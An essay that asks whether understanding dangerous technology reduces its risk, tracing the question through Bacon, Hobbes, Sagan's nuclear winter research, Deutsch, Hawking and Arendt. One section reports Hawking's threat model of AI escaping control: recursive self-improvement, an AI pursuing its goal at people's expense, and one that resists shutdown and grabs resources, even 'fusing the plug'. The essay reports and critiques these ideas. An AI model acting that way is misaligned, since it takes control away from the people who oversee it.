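# Does understanding a dangerous technology reduce its risk?

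## What "knowledge is power" claims and what it leaves out

The maxim "knowledge is power" goes back to the English philosopher and statesman Francis Bacon (1561–1626). Writers on dangerous technology often use it to argue for research, since someone who understands a reactor, a virus or a weapon can presumably manage it better than someone who does not. Critics answer that the same understanding also gives people new capabilities, often before anyone has learnt to control them. The two sides disagree about whether understanding a dangerous technology reduces its risk, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its size.

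Mixing household bleach with a cleaner that contains ammonia produces a poisonous gas. Manufacturers warn about this on the bottle, and people who read the warning keep the two apart, but a poisoner could use the same information. The fact has a *dual use*, meaning it serves both protective and harmful ends. Hardly anyone would want the warning removed, because far more people clean with bleach than want to poison someone, and because the gas fills one room, which a person who smells it can usually leave. The decision to print the warning would be much harder if the same two bottles could kill everyone in a city.

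### A remark about God

Bacon published the words in 1597, in a small book of ten English essays and twelve Latin pieces on religious subjects, the *Meditationes Sacrae*, according to the biographical introduction to Bacon's *The Advancement of Learning*. In *Nederlandsche spreekwoorden, spreekwijzen, uitdrukkingen en gezegden*, the Dutch lexicographer Stoett (1923) traced the proverb to the eleventh Latin piece, on heresies, where Bacon wrote *nam et ipsa scientia potestas est*, "for knowledge itself is also power". The translator of the 1598 English edition wrote "knowledge is power".

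The knowledge in that sentence is God's. Bacon is discussing heresies that deny God's power, including the view that sinful human acts depend on the human will alone, with no chain of causes behind them. On this view, God foresees such acts but does not bring them about. Bacon complains that this makes God's foresight of them idle and gives God's knowledge wider limits than his power. He then corrects himself in a parenthesis, because knowing is itself one of God's powers. More precisely, he says, the heresy makes the part of God's power by which God knows wider than the part by which God moves and acts.

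So the phrase began as a correction of wording in a theological argument, and that argument depends on the difference between knowing about something and being able to do something about it. Bacon thought it heresy to suppose such a gap in God, but it is common in people. A forecaster, for example, can see a hurricane coming but cannot turn it.

### Causes, effects and a small power

The version that bears on technology is in the *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon's proposal for a new scientific method. In the third aphorism, he writes that human knowledge and human power "meet in one", as translated in the Logic Museum's parallel Latin and English text, *Book I Preface, followed by aphorisms 1-68*. Another translation uses "synonymous", which is stronger than his Latin verb, *coincidunt*. His reason is that people who do not know the cause cannot produce the effect. He adds that anyone who wants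 to command nature has to obey it.

This makes knowledge necessary for power but not sufficient, and the aphorisms on either side show that Bacon recognized this. In the second aphorism, he writes that neither the bare hand nor the unaided understanding can achieve much without instruments. In the fourth, he writes that all a person can do is put natural bodies together or take them apart, and that nature, "working within", does the rest. Even the claim that knowledge is necessary needs some qualification, because in the eighth he admits that people owe the inventions they already have more to chance and experiment than to science. For example, brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

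The third aphorism therefore covers deliberate invention, in which people find a cause so that they can produce its effect on purpose. It leaves open whether the effect is good and whether it will stop when somebody wants it to. The fourth aphorism gives some reason to worry about stopping it. If people only bring the ingredients together and nature does the rest, their part may be over before the effect has properly begun.

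The Latin phrase people now quote, *scientia potentia est*, comes from Thomas Hobbes, who worked for Bacon as a secretary in his youth. In the Latin *Leviathan* of 1668, the sentence continues *sed parva*, "but a small one". Hobbes is listing the things that give a person power, and he ranks science low because outstanding knowledge is rare and only people who have some of it can recognise it in others. He made much the same point in the English version of 1651, in the passage that SparkNotes reprints, where he wrote, "The sciences are small powers". The Latin may not simply be a translation of the English, since Jonathan Bennett notes in his edition of *Leviathan* that it is not always clear in which language Hobbes first wrote a given part.

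When Hobbes calls the power of science small in *Leviathan*, he means the standing it gives a person among others, not what it can do to the physical world. In *De Corpore* (1655), he wrote that "the end of knowledge is power" and that all speculation aims at some action. In the same chapter of *Leviathan*, he holds that a man's true value is no more than what others think it is. Recognition matters for safety because an engineer who knows that a valve will fail has very little power to prevent the failure if the managers cannot tell that she knows.

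### Salomon's House

Bacon did not treat knowledge as harmless. His unfinished fable *New Atlantis*, published in 1626, centres on Salomon's House, a research college on the imaginary island of Bensalem. Samuel Hartlib and his circle were among those who tried to copy the college in seventeenth-century England, according to the catalogue entry in the Museum of the History of Science's *New Atlantis*.

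In the text at Project Gutenberg, one of the college's fathers tells a visitor that it exists to learn the causes of things and to extend human power to "the effecting of all things possible". Much of the work he describes is benign, such as making medicines, better fruit and fresh water from salt, but the scholars also try poisons on animals, build guns more violent than any in Europe, and make new kinds of gunpowder and "wild-fires burning in water, and unquenchable". They honour the monk who invented gunpowder with a statue, alongside the inventors of music and of bread.

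These scholars also meet to decide which of their discoveries to publish. They swear an oath to conceal "those which we think fit to keep secret", and they reveal some of these secrets to the state but not others. *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, a modern lecture, explains the practice as a way of withholding what might harm mankind. That is a natural reading, given the wildfire, but the father who describes the college gives no reason for the secrecy. The college also sends twelve men abroad under false nationalities to collect other countries' books and experiments, so it may be guarding an advantage. The passage does show that Bacon could imagine a wise institution devoted to knowledge that did not assume every finding should be shared. He put the check at publication, though, and the father mentions no experiment that the college declined to run.

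Elsewhere Bacon did name a danger in knowledge itself. Artis (2019), in *Trinitarian Roots of Francis Bacon's Pragmatism*, quotes a 1605 passage in which Bacon writes that knowledge without charity, meaning selfless love, has in it "some Nature of venome or malignitie". Bacon says the venom's effect is "swelling", or pride, so he is concerned more with the scholar's character than with anything the scholar might build.

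Artis goes further and argues that Bacon thought only an investigator with the right moral disposition could gain knowledge that works. That would mean malicious people could never learn anything useful, which is hard to believe now, since a person can understand a warning on a bottle without caring about others. The lecture on *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon* attributes a more modest view to him, that power over nature is neither good nor evil in itself and that everything depends on whether charity governs its use. On either reading, Bacon relied on a moral condition that the maxim leaves out.

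None of this made Bacon a pessimist about science. At the start of *The Great Instauration*, his plan for the renewal of learning, he traced "mischiefs innumerable" to people's ignorance of things. He was surely right that ignorance does harm, but it does not follow that each addition to knowledge reduces that harm.

### Kinds of knowledge and kinds of harm

Part of the problem is that the word "knowledge" covers several things. Bacon came close to a useful distinction in his second aphorism, which says that a hand tool either starts a motion or guides it. *Capability knowledge* is knowledge of how to produce an effect, such as the recipe for the college's wildfire. *Control knowledge* is knowledge of how to prevent, limit or stop an unwanted effect. If the fire really is unquenchable, its makers lack the most important piece of control knowledge. *Knowledge of effects* is knowledge of what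 would happen if a technology failed or somebody used it, such as how far the fire would spread through a crowded harbour, and it need not help anyone light the fire.

Salomon's House had something like all of these types of knowledge. Its members toured the cities to forecast plagues, storms, floods and comets, and advised people on prevention and remedy. The forecasts are close to knowledge of effects, except that they concern nature instead of a machine, and the advice is control knowledge. The same fact can also be a different type of knowledge for different people. The fact that bleach and ammonia make a poisonous gas is knowledge of effects for someone cleaning a bath and capability knowledge for a poisoner.

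We also need to distinguish accidents, misuse and loss of control, because knowledge that helps with one may do nothing about another or make it worse. An *accident* is unintended harm, as when a workman drops a pot of wildfire. *Misuse* is intended harm, as when a raider burns a port with it. *Loss of control* is a state in which the people responsible can no longer correct or stop what they started. It can follow from an accident, from misuse, or from ordinary use that went as planned for a while, and it may last some time before it hurts anyone. A study of why the pots break will protect the workman, but it will also give the raider more reliable pots.

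### Four claims in one

People who move from "knowledge is power" to a case for research usually make four claims as if they were one:

1. Knowledge lets us act.
2. Knowledge lets us control what we do.
3. More knowledge lowers risk.
4. Therefore we should investigate.

Bacon's aphorism supports only the claim that knowledge enables people to act, and even then they also need materials, instruments and skill. If a student understands roughly how a nuclear bomb works but has no uranium, other people are safe because the student lacks uranium, not because of anything the student does or doesn't know.

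Getting from action to control requires a bigger assumption, that the inquiry will yield control knowledge along with capability knowledge. Nothing guarantees that it will. There may be no way to stop the effect, or researchers may find one twenty years too late. Even when the control knowledge exists, it has to reach the people who run the technology, and they have to believe it, a difficulty Hobbes noticed about science in general.

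Even if they do believe it, lower risk does not follow, because risk is the total across all the ways a technology can do harm and everyone who can use it. In an invented example, a new finding about an industrial process cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people from 2% to 1%, which saves 10 lives a year on average. The same finding raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 0.01% to 0.03%, which adds 20 deaths a year on average. The finding therefore halves the chance of an accident but increases average deaths by 10 a year. With other figures, it would clearly reduce the risk. So the claim that more knowledge lowers risk assumes that the control people gain outweighs the new capability for harm, counting everyone the finding reaches. It also assumes that operators keep the safety gain rather than use it up by running the process harder.

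The last step, unlike the others, is about what people ought to do, so it needs premises about the alternatives to the research and what its benefits are worth. Even if a line of research would lower the risk from some machine, not building the machine might lower it further and cost less. The research may itself be hazardous. But people may reasonably accept some extra risk for a cure or a source of energy, so research can be worth doing even where more knowledge does not lower risk. Holding back also adds little safety if someone else is about to make the same discovery.

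The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that ignorance of powerful technology was itself the danger, while the physicist Stephen Hawking feared that our power would grow faster than our wisdom in using it. Stated this broadly, the two views are hard to test against each other, but their premises are easier to test. For example, we can partly check from records whether engineers who understand a machine better have fewer accidents with it. We can also ask whether a researcher who publishes a weakness helps the people who would exploit it more than the people who would repair it.

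Other disputes are about how people behave. Salomon's House could keep its secrets on an island that nobody else knew about, but it is much less clear that anyone can stop a line of research, or withhold its results, when rivals are working on the same problem. Safety gains may not last either, because a driver with better brakes may just drive faster. And some technologies change so quickly that their builders may finish the next version before anyone properly understands the current one.

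## The case that ignorance is the danger: Sagan and Deutsch

Sagan made his case for understanding to the general public, mostly in magazines. In *Why We Need to Understand Science*, an article for the American newspaper supplement *Parade*, Sagan (1989) described a driver who met him at an airport and was eager to talk about science, but whose questions were about UFOs, crystals, astrology and messages from the dead. Sagan thought the man was intelligent and curious, and blamed society for letting almost no real science reach him.

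### Dependence without understanding

Sagan worried about the driver's ignorance because people like the driver vote. Americans depend on science and technology for their jobs, health and defence, yet Sagan cited a survey that classed 94% of them as scientifically illiterate. They and their representatives have to decide what to do about radioactive waste, ozone depletion, airline safety and new missiles. If they don't understand these issues, they will decide some of them badly, and powerful technology makes bad decisions more harmful. Sagan called this "a clear prescription for disaster".

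In *Wonder and Skepticism*, an essay for *Skeptical Inquirer*, Sagan (1995) also feared a future America in which a very few people controlled the technology and nobody who represented the public even grasped the issues. Citizens could then only hope that the people in charge were doing a good job, and Sagan thought modern technology was too formidable to rely on that hope. On this argument, a country whose engineers understand their machines perfectly can still be in danger if nobody else can tell when the engineers or their employers are wrong.

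His remedy was therefore public understanding rather than more research on reactors or weapons. He wanted people to learn some science, but he cared more that they get into the habit of considering several explanations, checking each against the facts, and not accepting a claim just because someone important makes it. He argued that scientists are as fallible as anyone but catch many of their errors because they expect harsh criticism and give their highest honours to people who prove revered predecessors wrong. He made the same case at book length in *The Demon-Haunted World*. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, reviewing it in The New York Review of Books in January 1997, described it as largely a collection of articles from *Parade* and other popular publications.

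Sagan acknowledged that science had done harm. In the 1989 article, he wrote that scientists had conceived nuclear weapons, pressed their political leaders to get them first, and arranged to manufacture 60,000 of them. He also listed thalidomide, nerve gas and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer. He called science a double-edged sword but thought there was "no way back", because advances in medicine and agriculture had saved more lives than all the wars in history had taken.

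That is a good argument against giving up science as a whole, but a much weaker one against giving up a single weapon or line of research, which a country could do without losing antibiotics. Expert understanding also does not guarantee safety. The physicists who urged their governments to build the bomb understood it better than anyone else alive, and they made the world more dangerous. Sagan's argument is strongest if the understanding reaches people who can refuse a dangerous technology.

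### A discovery that began on Mars

Sagan's own work on nuclear winter is probably the best example of the understanding he wanted. He and four colleagues published it in *Science* as *Nuclear winter* (1983), a paper usually called TTAPS after the authors' initials. It is about the climate after a nuclear war, so it consists almost entirely of knowledge of effects.

In *Nuclear Winter*, another *Parade* article, Sagan (1983) described how the work began. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached Mars in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet. The dust absorbed sunlight high in the atmosphere, which warmed the air there and cooled the ground. Sagan and his colleagues could calculate how cold the ground should be from the amount of dust. They then applied the method to volcanic eruptions on Earth and calculated that the ground should cool by a fraction of a degree, which agreed well with measurements.

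A nuclear war would raise dust too, more than 100,000 tons of fine particles for each megaton exploded at ground level. The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out that burning cities and forests would also produce enormous amounts of smoke. The TTAPS team estimated the dust and smoke from each of several dozen imaginary wars, then calculated how much sunlight they would absorb, how far the temperature would fall, and how long the particles would take to settle.

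In the main scenario, the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. Sunlight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal. Away from the coasts, land temperatures dropped to −25°C and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. Most survivors of the bombs would have starved. A much smaller war surprised the team more. It used only 100 megatons, all on cities, but was almost as bad because the cities produced so much smoke.

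In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), a *Foreign Affairs* article for policymakers, Sagan put the threshold for a climatic disaster very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. A convincing first strike would need at least 2,200, so a country that launched one might destroy itself even if its enemy never fired back. Sagan hoped that leaders who understood this would be less likely to attack. Leaders on both sides had to know about the danger for this to work, so the safety benefit depended partly on openness.

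The TTAPS paper could have helped a military planner, even though nobody could build a bomb from it. Sagan predicted that its results would lead to calls for small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground before they explode, because these would start fewer fires. He thought such weapons would be destabilizing because they would be ideal for a first strike that spared the attacker's climate. So even knowledge of a weapon's effects could have made an attack more tempting, because an attacker would know which effects to avoid.

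It is hard to show how much the finding restrained anyone. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes the later fall in the risk of a large nuclear war to the end of the Cold War, the collapse of the Soviet Union and arms reduction treaties. Knowing about a disaster can give people a reason to avoid it, but here they had other reasons too.

### How cold would it get?

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan wrote that the model was incomplete because it tracked how particles moved up and down but not how they spread between regions. He estimated that winds might reduce a 40°C drop in temperature to about 30°C. In *Parade*, he reported the larger drop and said only in general terms that winds might thin the smoke. Other omissions could have made the real outcome worse. For example, sunlight would heat the smoke, which might then stay up longer than the team had assumed.

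Pro-nuclear conservatives attacked Sagan, as did scientists who resented his using his fame for advocacy, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Edward Teller, a nuclear physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory and one of his main opponents, called him a "propagandizer". According to Ross, Teller argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know what a war would do to the climate, but did not directly deny that it could cause cooling.

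The TTAPS team revised its estimates in *Climate and Smoke* in 1990, with the help of three-dimensional climate models. The original paper had projected an average cooling over land of 10° to 25°C, and the new one projected 10° to 20°C for northern mid-latitudes in midsummer. The two ranges are close partly because large corrections offset each other. The newer inventories of some fuels, such as construction lumber, were a half to a third of the earliest ones, but the new average for soot produced per ton of fuel was five or six times the old one.

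These scientists were assessing their own theory, and not everyone read the later work as they did. *On predictions of nuclear winter from Kuwaiti oil well fires*, a 1991 opinion piece from Johnston's Archive, described the newer studies as predicting a "nuclear autumn" and complained that none had confirmed Sagan's severe result for a small war.

The piece responded to a forecast that went badly wrong. In January 1991, as Iraqi forces began to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan said on television that the effects would be very similar to those of Tambora (Discover, 1992). The Indonesian volcano's 1815 eruption led to a "year without a summer" in Europe and North America. Sagan thought South Asia was especially at risk. About a week later, he wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that the smoke could cool much of the Northern Hemisphere and demonstrate the nuclear winter theory, according to the Dallas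 Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992).

The cooling did not happen. The physicist Fred Singer, who had debated Sagan on the same television programme, later wrote for the Independent Institute that the smoke rained out after a few days. Singer was not neutral, but Sagan agreed that he himself had been wrong and acknowledged in *The Demon-Haunted World* that little of the smoke had reached the stratosphere, the layer above the weather.

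The failure counts against Sagan's confidence more than against the whole theory. Nuclear winter requires that fires lift soot very high and that soot at that height cools the ground. Kuwait's smoke mostly stayed low, so it didn't test the cooling effect. Kuwait did show that huge fires can burn for months without lifting enough soot, though burning cities may or may not behave differently.

Ross reports that the published studies largely agree that enough soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling, but still conflict on whether that much would get there. University scientists have generally found that it would, while scientists at the American weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their judgement, though he accepts that many of the uncertainties are real.

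The most thorough recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested. The committee ran no climate models and did not estimate how much any particular war would cool the planet. It found some of the largest uncertainties in the fires and their emissions, since researchers know little about what would burn in a modern city. It called for systematic comparisons between models and noted that many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies urged less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

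The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, the top of the range Sagan gave for his threshold in 1983. So the question remains open even though arsenals have shrunk, and a United Nations panel is due to report on it in 2027. After more than forty years of research, nuclear winter is a serious possibility, but no single temperature estimate is reliable.

### Whom should a voter believe?

Lewontin disliked superstition as much as Sagan did, but in The New York Review of Books he argued that Sagan's programme faced a contradiction. Sagan wanted people to stop relying on authority, but science is now so large, and so contrary to common sense, that nobody, including scientists outside their own fields, can retrace the reasoning behind most of it. Lewontin himself had to trust physicists about quantum physics and Sagan about the solar system. He concluded that people become free through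 the power to discover the truth, and admitted that nobody knew how to give them that power.

The nuclear winter dispute illustrates his point. A voter cannot work out how high soot will rise from a burning city. If she looks at motives instead, she will find a television celebrity who opposed the arms race on one side and people who design warheads on the other. Even a voter with a physics degree could not check everything, because the National Academies committee needed classified information for the first phase of its work.

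Sagan could reply that he never expected voters to redo the calculations. Lewontin recognized that Sagan saw the limits of spreading facts alone. A sceptical person can ask whether independent groups have reached the same result, whether the experts say how sure they are, and whether their earlier forecasts came true. Anyone who remembered Sagan's warning about Kuwait could see a year later that it had not come true, and could trust him a little less about smoke without knowing any atmospheric physics.

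This seems a fair answer to the charge of contradiction, but it narrows Sagan's claim. Sceptical habits help most where experts have a record that outsiders can check, and much less with events that have never happened, such as a large nuclear war, even though mistakes about those could do the most harm.

Lewontin also objected that people can explain a thing without being able to do anything about it. A faulty gene may explain a disease, but to treat it, a doctor may need to supply the normal protein in the right cells, at the right time and in the right amount. He wrote that the discovery of DNA's role in cancer had so far had "absolutely no consequence" for treatment or prevention.

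That example has dated, because in 2001 American regulators approved imatinib, which treats one type of leukaemia by blocking a protein that an abnormal gene produces. But researchers had first noticed the abnormal chromosome in 1960, so patients waited about forty years for the treatment. The delay does not refute the view that knowledge solves problems, but the drug would probably have come too late for someone who fell ill in 1970.

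### Soluble in principle, solved in time

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a much stronger claim than Sagan. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that if the laws of physics permit something, the only thing that can stop people from achieving it is not knowing how. He concludes in *The Principle of Optimism*, an extract from the same book, that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." No law of nature requires a disease to kill children, for example, so when one does, it is because people don't know how to save them.

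Deutsch uses this thesis against the precautionary principle, by which he means the rule that people should avoid anything not known to be safe. The rule may protect them from a harmful invention, but not from dangers they already face and have not noticed. If people stop learning, those dangers will remain, and people will be less able to deal with them or to recover from a disaster.

The history of nuclear winter supports him on this. Sagan stressed that scientists had discovered several of the worst effects of nuclear weapons by chance. Few people trying to understand nuclear war in 1971 would have funded a spacecraft to orbit Mars. A society that allowed only research with an obvious protective use might never have learnt about the danger. But the warning was needed only because physicists had earlier succeeded in building the bomb.

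Deutsch's thesis that problems are soluble also doesn't guarantee that people will solve them in time. He describes optimism as a way of "explaining failure, not prophesying success", and writes that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he restated his position for Horgan and added that the knowledge is attainable, but it could still come too late.

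Even a known solution can work too slowly. In 1995, Sagan expected the ozone layer to need about a hundred years to heal after the world stopped making CFCs and related chemicals. Chemists already knew what caused the damage and governments were ending production, but he still thought his great-grandchildren's generation would suffer from it.

Faster research would presumably help, but how much depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years, and researchers need 30 years to learn how to deflect it. If they worked twice as fast, they would know how in 15 years, 10 years before the impact. Suppose instead researchers will invent a terrible weapon in 20 years and a defence against it in 30. If all research went twice as fast, the weapon would arrive in 10 years and the defence in 15.

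In the second case, the unprotected period shrinks from ten years to five, which helps, but it also begins ten years earlier, so governments have less time to agree on rules. If someone would use the weapon within a year of its invention, faster research would only make the attack happen sooner. The defence might also never arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this possibility to drawing a fatal ball from an urn of inventions. Deutsch's principle doesn't guarantee that protective knowledge comes first.

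Deutsch could say that the missing knowledge in such a case is moral or political. In an interview on the radio station KERA (2011), the host asked him whether people could trust themselves to use their new abilities for good. He treated this as part of the question of whether moral knowledge can grow as scientific knowledge has, and answered that there is an objective difference between right and wrong.

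If moral knowledge counts, a nuclear war would also result from insufficient knowledge, and the thesis becomes easier to defend. But it then gives much less support to research on any particular technology, since a country could double its number of physicists and learn nothing new about how to keep the peace.

Sagan worried about the same imbalance in his book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He accepted that science and technology had produced many of the dangers people face, but he thought the deeper cause was that human wisdom had not kept up with human power. For example, he warned that a method for deflecting asteroids could also be used to aim one at the Earth. He imagined civilizations on other planets that discover the laws of nature and quickly gain the power to destroy themselves. In his account, the ones that survive place limits on what anyone may do, which requires more than the scientific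 literacy he had called for in *Parade*.

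## The case that power outruns wisdom: Hawking, Arendt, Anders and Jonas

Hawking shared Sagan's worry that wisdom was lagging behind power. At the Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2015, he called the future a "race between the growing power of technology" and the wisdom with which people use it, according to Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015). He was not against technology, and relied on a computer to speak because he had motor neurone disease. In December 2014, he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence ‘could spell end of human race’* adds that he also called the primitive AI of the time very useful and demonstrated new software that predicted his words so he could write faster.

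### Progress will not stop

Hawking gave the argument in its plainest form in January 2016, when he answered audience questions at his BBC Reith Lectures. According to BBC News' *Hawking*, he listed nuclear war, global warming and engineered viruses among the dangers people have made for themselves, and expected further progress to bring new ones. He then said, "We are not going to stop making progress, or reverse it". His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

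1. Progress in science and technology creates new dangers.
2. People will not stop progress or reverse it.
3. Therefore they have to recognise the dangers and control them.

The conclusion is useful only if control is possible. Hawking said he was an optimist and believed control was possible, but the BBC's report gives no reason for his confidence. Someone without his optimism could accept both premises and despair.

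The second premise is about progress as a whole, so, like Sagan's "no way back", it leaves room to stop a particular project. Hawking wanted to stop at least one. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, a chapter of his posthumous book *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), he wrote that the best time to stop an arms race in autonomous weapons was now. His argument therefore needs only the narrower premise that some dangerous work will continue whatever any one country or laboratory decides. Whether this is true of a given line of research is a historical question.

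Hawking also saw that control could be dangerous. In *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally ‘Destroy Us All’*, Abramson (2017) reports Hawking's view that aggression had helped people survive since civilization began but could destroy them now that technology was advancing so fast. Hawking wanted people to identify threats sooner and thought this might require some form of world government, which "might become a tyranny", according to The Express Tribune's *Technological advancements may destroy human race, warns Stephen Hawking*. So whoever controlled the technology would need wisdom too.

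### How an AI might escape control

According to CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015), Hawking said at Zeitgeist that people worried in the short term about who controls AI, but that the long-term concern would be whether anyone could control it. He described several steps by which useful software could lead to that loss of control.

Hawking began with the claim that there is no deep difference between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can, so computers could in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. Once an AI was better than people at designing AI, it could improve its own design, then use its improved abilities to do so again. Hawking thought this might produce machines whose intelligence exceeded ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. Biological evolution is far too slow for people to keep up.

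Hawking told Reddit users that the "real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," in answers reprinted in Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015). He compared people to ants whose anthill stands where someone is building a hydroelectric dam. The builder floods the anthill without ill will, and an AI very good at reaching its goal might treat people the same way if the goal left out something they needed.

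A biologist objected that living things compete for resources because natural selection favoured those that did, and nobody has bred computers that way. Hawking agreed that a designed system could have any goal. But he cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's point that a very intelligent system would probably try to survive and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. For example, a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would calculate fewer of them if somebody switched it off. This makes the option of pulling the plug less reassuring. In *Brief Answers*, Hawking responded to that option with a joke about a computer that fuses the plug.

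The most doubtful step is repeated self-improvement. If every round makes a system 10% better, it will be more than 100 times better after 50 rounds. But if improvements get harder to find, and the first round adds 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the system will never be more than about 21% better than at the start. Hawking offered no evidence about which pattern to expect, and he warned people not to trust anyone who claimed to know when human-level AI would arrive. Researchers can now measure how much AI speeds up work on AI, which was hardly possible in his lifetime.

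### Research on the right thing

Hawking responded to these dangers by asking for more research. At the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge in October 2016, he said that the creation of AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilization, but also the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", according to the transcript, *LCFI Launch*. He said that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014 because nobody yet knew whether powerful AI would be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He described the centre's work as crucial to the future of the species. Its first projects included work on regulating autonomous weapons, according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*.

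On Reddit, Hawking said that it might take decades to learn how to make AI beneficial, so researchers should start at once rather than the night before someone switches on the first strong AI. In *Brief Answers*, he imagined a superior alien civilization sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. He wrote that we probably wouldn't just reply that we'd leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how people had responded to AI. At the Reith Lectures, he agreed with Sagan that citizens of a democracy need a basic understanding of science to make decisions about the future.

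Hawking accepted much of the case for knowledge, but he rejected the idea that people could pursue any knowledge they liked and trust that safety would follow. In effect, he wanted people to learn how to control a technology before they learned how to give it its most dangerous capabilities.

It may be impossible to finish the safety work before building a machine if people can learn to control it only by building it. On Reddit, Hawking suggested that AI researchers should change their goal from "pure undirected artificial intelligence" to beneficial intelligence. Safety work would then be part of the research, so they would not have to finish it first. But the people who pay for the research would have to want this too, and a company in a hurry may not.

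### A small chance every year

Hawking also made a numerical argument at the Reith Lectures. He said that the chance of a disaster to the Earth in any one year might be quite low, but that it adds up and becomes "a near certainty in the next thousand or ten thousand years". If the yearly chance is *p*, and it stays the same, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance of getting through one year safely, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance of getting through *n* years safely. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of a disaster is about 10% over a century, 63% over 1,000 years and 99.995% over 10,000 years.

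Hawking did not give a value for *p*, but we can estimate it from what he said. If "near certainty" means 95%, the yearly chance of disaster is about 0.3% if disaster becomes nearly certain within 1,000 years, and about 0.03% if it takes 10,000. He thought people would not have self-sustaining colonies in space for at least a hundred years and would need to be very careful until then. The chance of disaster over that century would be 26% at the higher rate and 3% at the lower. Hawking mentioned both time spans in one sentence, but they imply very different levels of danger for people now alive.

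A constant *p* is a reasonable assumption for large asteroid impacts, whose natural rate hardly changes over 10,000 years, but a bad one for technology, since inventions can raise the yearly chance of a disaster and safeguards can lower it. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every century, the chance of a disaster within 500 years is about 96%. If the yearly chance halves every century instead, the total chance never goes above about 18%.

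Uncertainty about *p* also matters. If *p* is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a disaster in 10,000 years is about 50% rather than 99.995%. The formula shows that a risk people never reduce will eventually lead to disaster. It doesn't show that they will fail to reduce it, and Hawking thought they could.

Hawking was more definite in *Brief Answers*, where he predicted that nuclear war or environmental calamity would cripple the Earth within the next 1,000 years, according to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). He expected some people to have left by then. A colony on another planet would survive a nuclear war on Earth, but it would offer much less protection against an AI that could also travel there.

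### What would count as winning?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks to humanity and had Hawking on its advisory board, described the race in more detail in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016). He explains that power grows faster and faster because people use each breakthrough to make the next. Wisdom has usually come from mistakes. People invented fire and later fire extinguishers, then cars and later seat belts and airbags. This lag mattered little because wisdom could catch up. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, Tegmark thinks people need to get things right the first time, because they may not get a second chance. Hawking used almost the same passage about fire in *Brief Answers*.

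One could object that people did not get nuclear weapons right the first time and are still here. Tegmark says that the world has come close to accidental nuclear war more than a dozen times. Safeguards may have prevented war, or people may have been lucky, and we can't tell which from the number of incidents alone.

It is also unclear what either side of the race consists of. People can measure a bomb's power in megatons, but wisdom has no such unit. If "wisdom" just means whatever prevents disaster, then the claim that wisdom has to win is true by definition, and nobody could check who is ahead before the end. Tegmark has in mind technical work on safety and better incentives. He blames many failures on a bad *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone, even though everyone would be better off if they all did. For example, a fishing crew that cuts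 its catch loses money, while the other crews empty the sea anyway.

We could measure the race between power and wisdom by comparing when people became able to cause each serious harm with when they had a working way to prevent it. Manufacturers began using CFCs as refrigerants around 1930. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987. It therefore took more than forty years to discover the problem and another thirteen to agree on what to do. Research on effects could have shortened the first delay, but the second depended mostly on incentives and politics. This measure works best in hindsight, since nobody in 1930 knew that CFCs threatened the ozone layer.

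### Able to do it, unable to grasp it

Hawking and Tegmark both thought wisdom could outpace the power of technology. Hannah Arendt, Günther Anders and Hans Jonas, philosophers who had studied under Martin Heidegger and fled the Nazis, gave reasons to think the gap between the two might be much harder to close.

Arendt began *The Human Condition* (1958) with the launch of the first satellite, then described a crisis in the sciences. Researchers could write their findings as equations and prove them by building things that worked, but could no longer put them into ordinary speech. She wrote that people might never be able to think and speak about what they could do. If know-how and thought had separated for good, people would be "thoughtless creatures at the mercy of every gadget which is technically possible", and might need machines to think and speak for them.

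Arendt was careful to say "if", and added that nobody yet knew whether the situation was final. She still argued that whether to use a scientific power is a political question, which people can settle only by talking to each other. She therefore thought it might be wise to distrust the political judgement of scientists as scientists, less because they had built the atomic bomb than because they worked in a world where "speech has lost its power".

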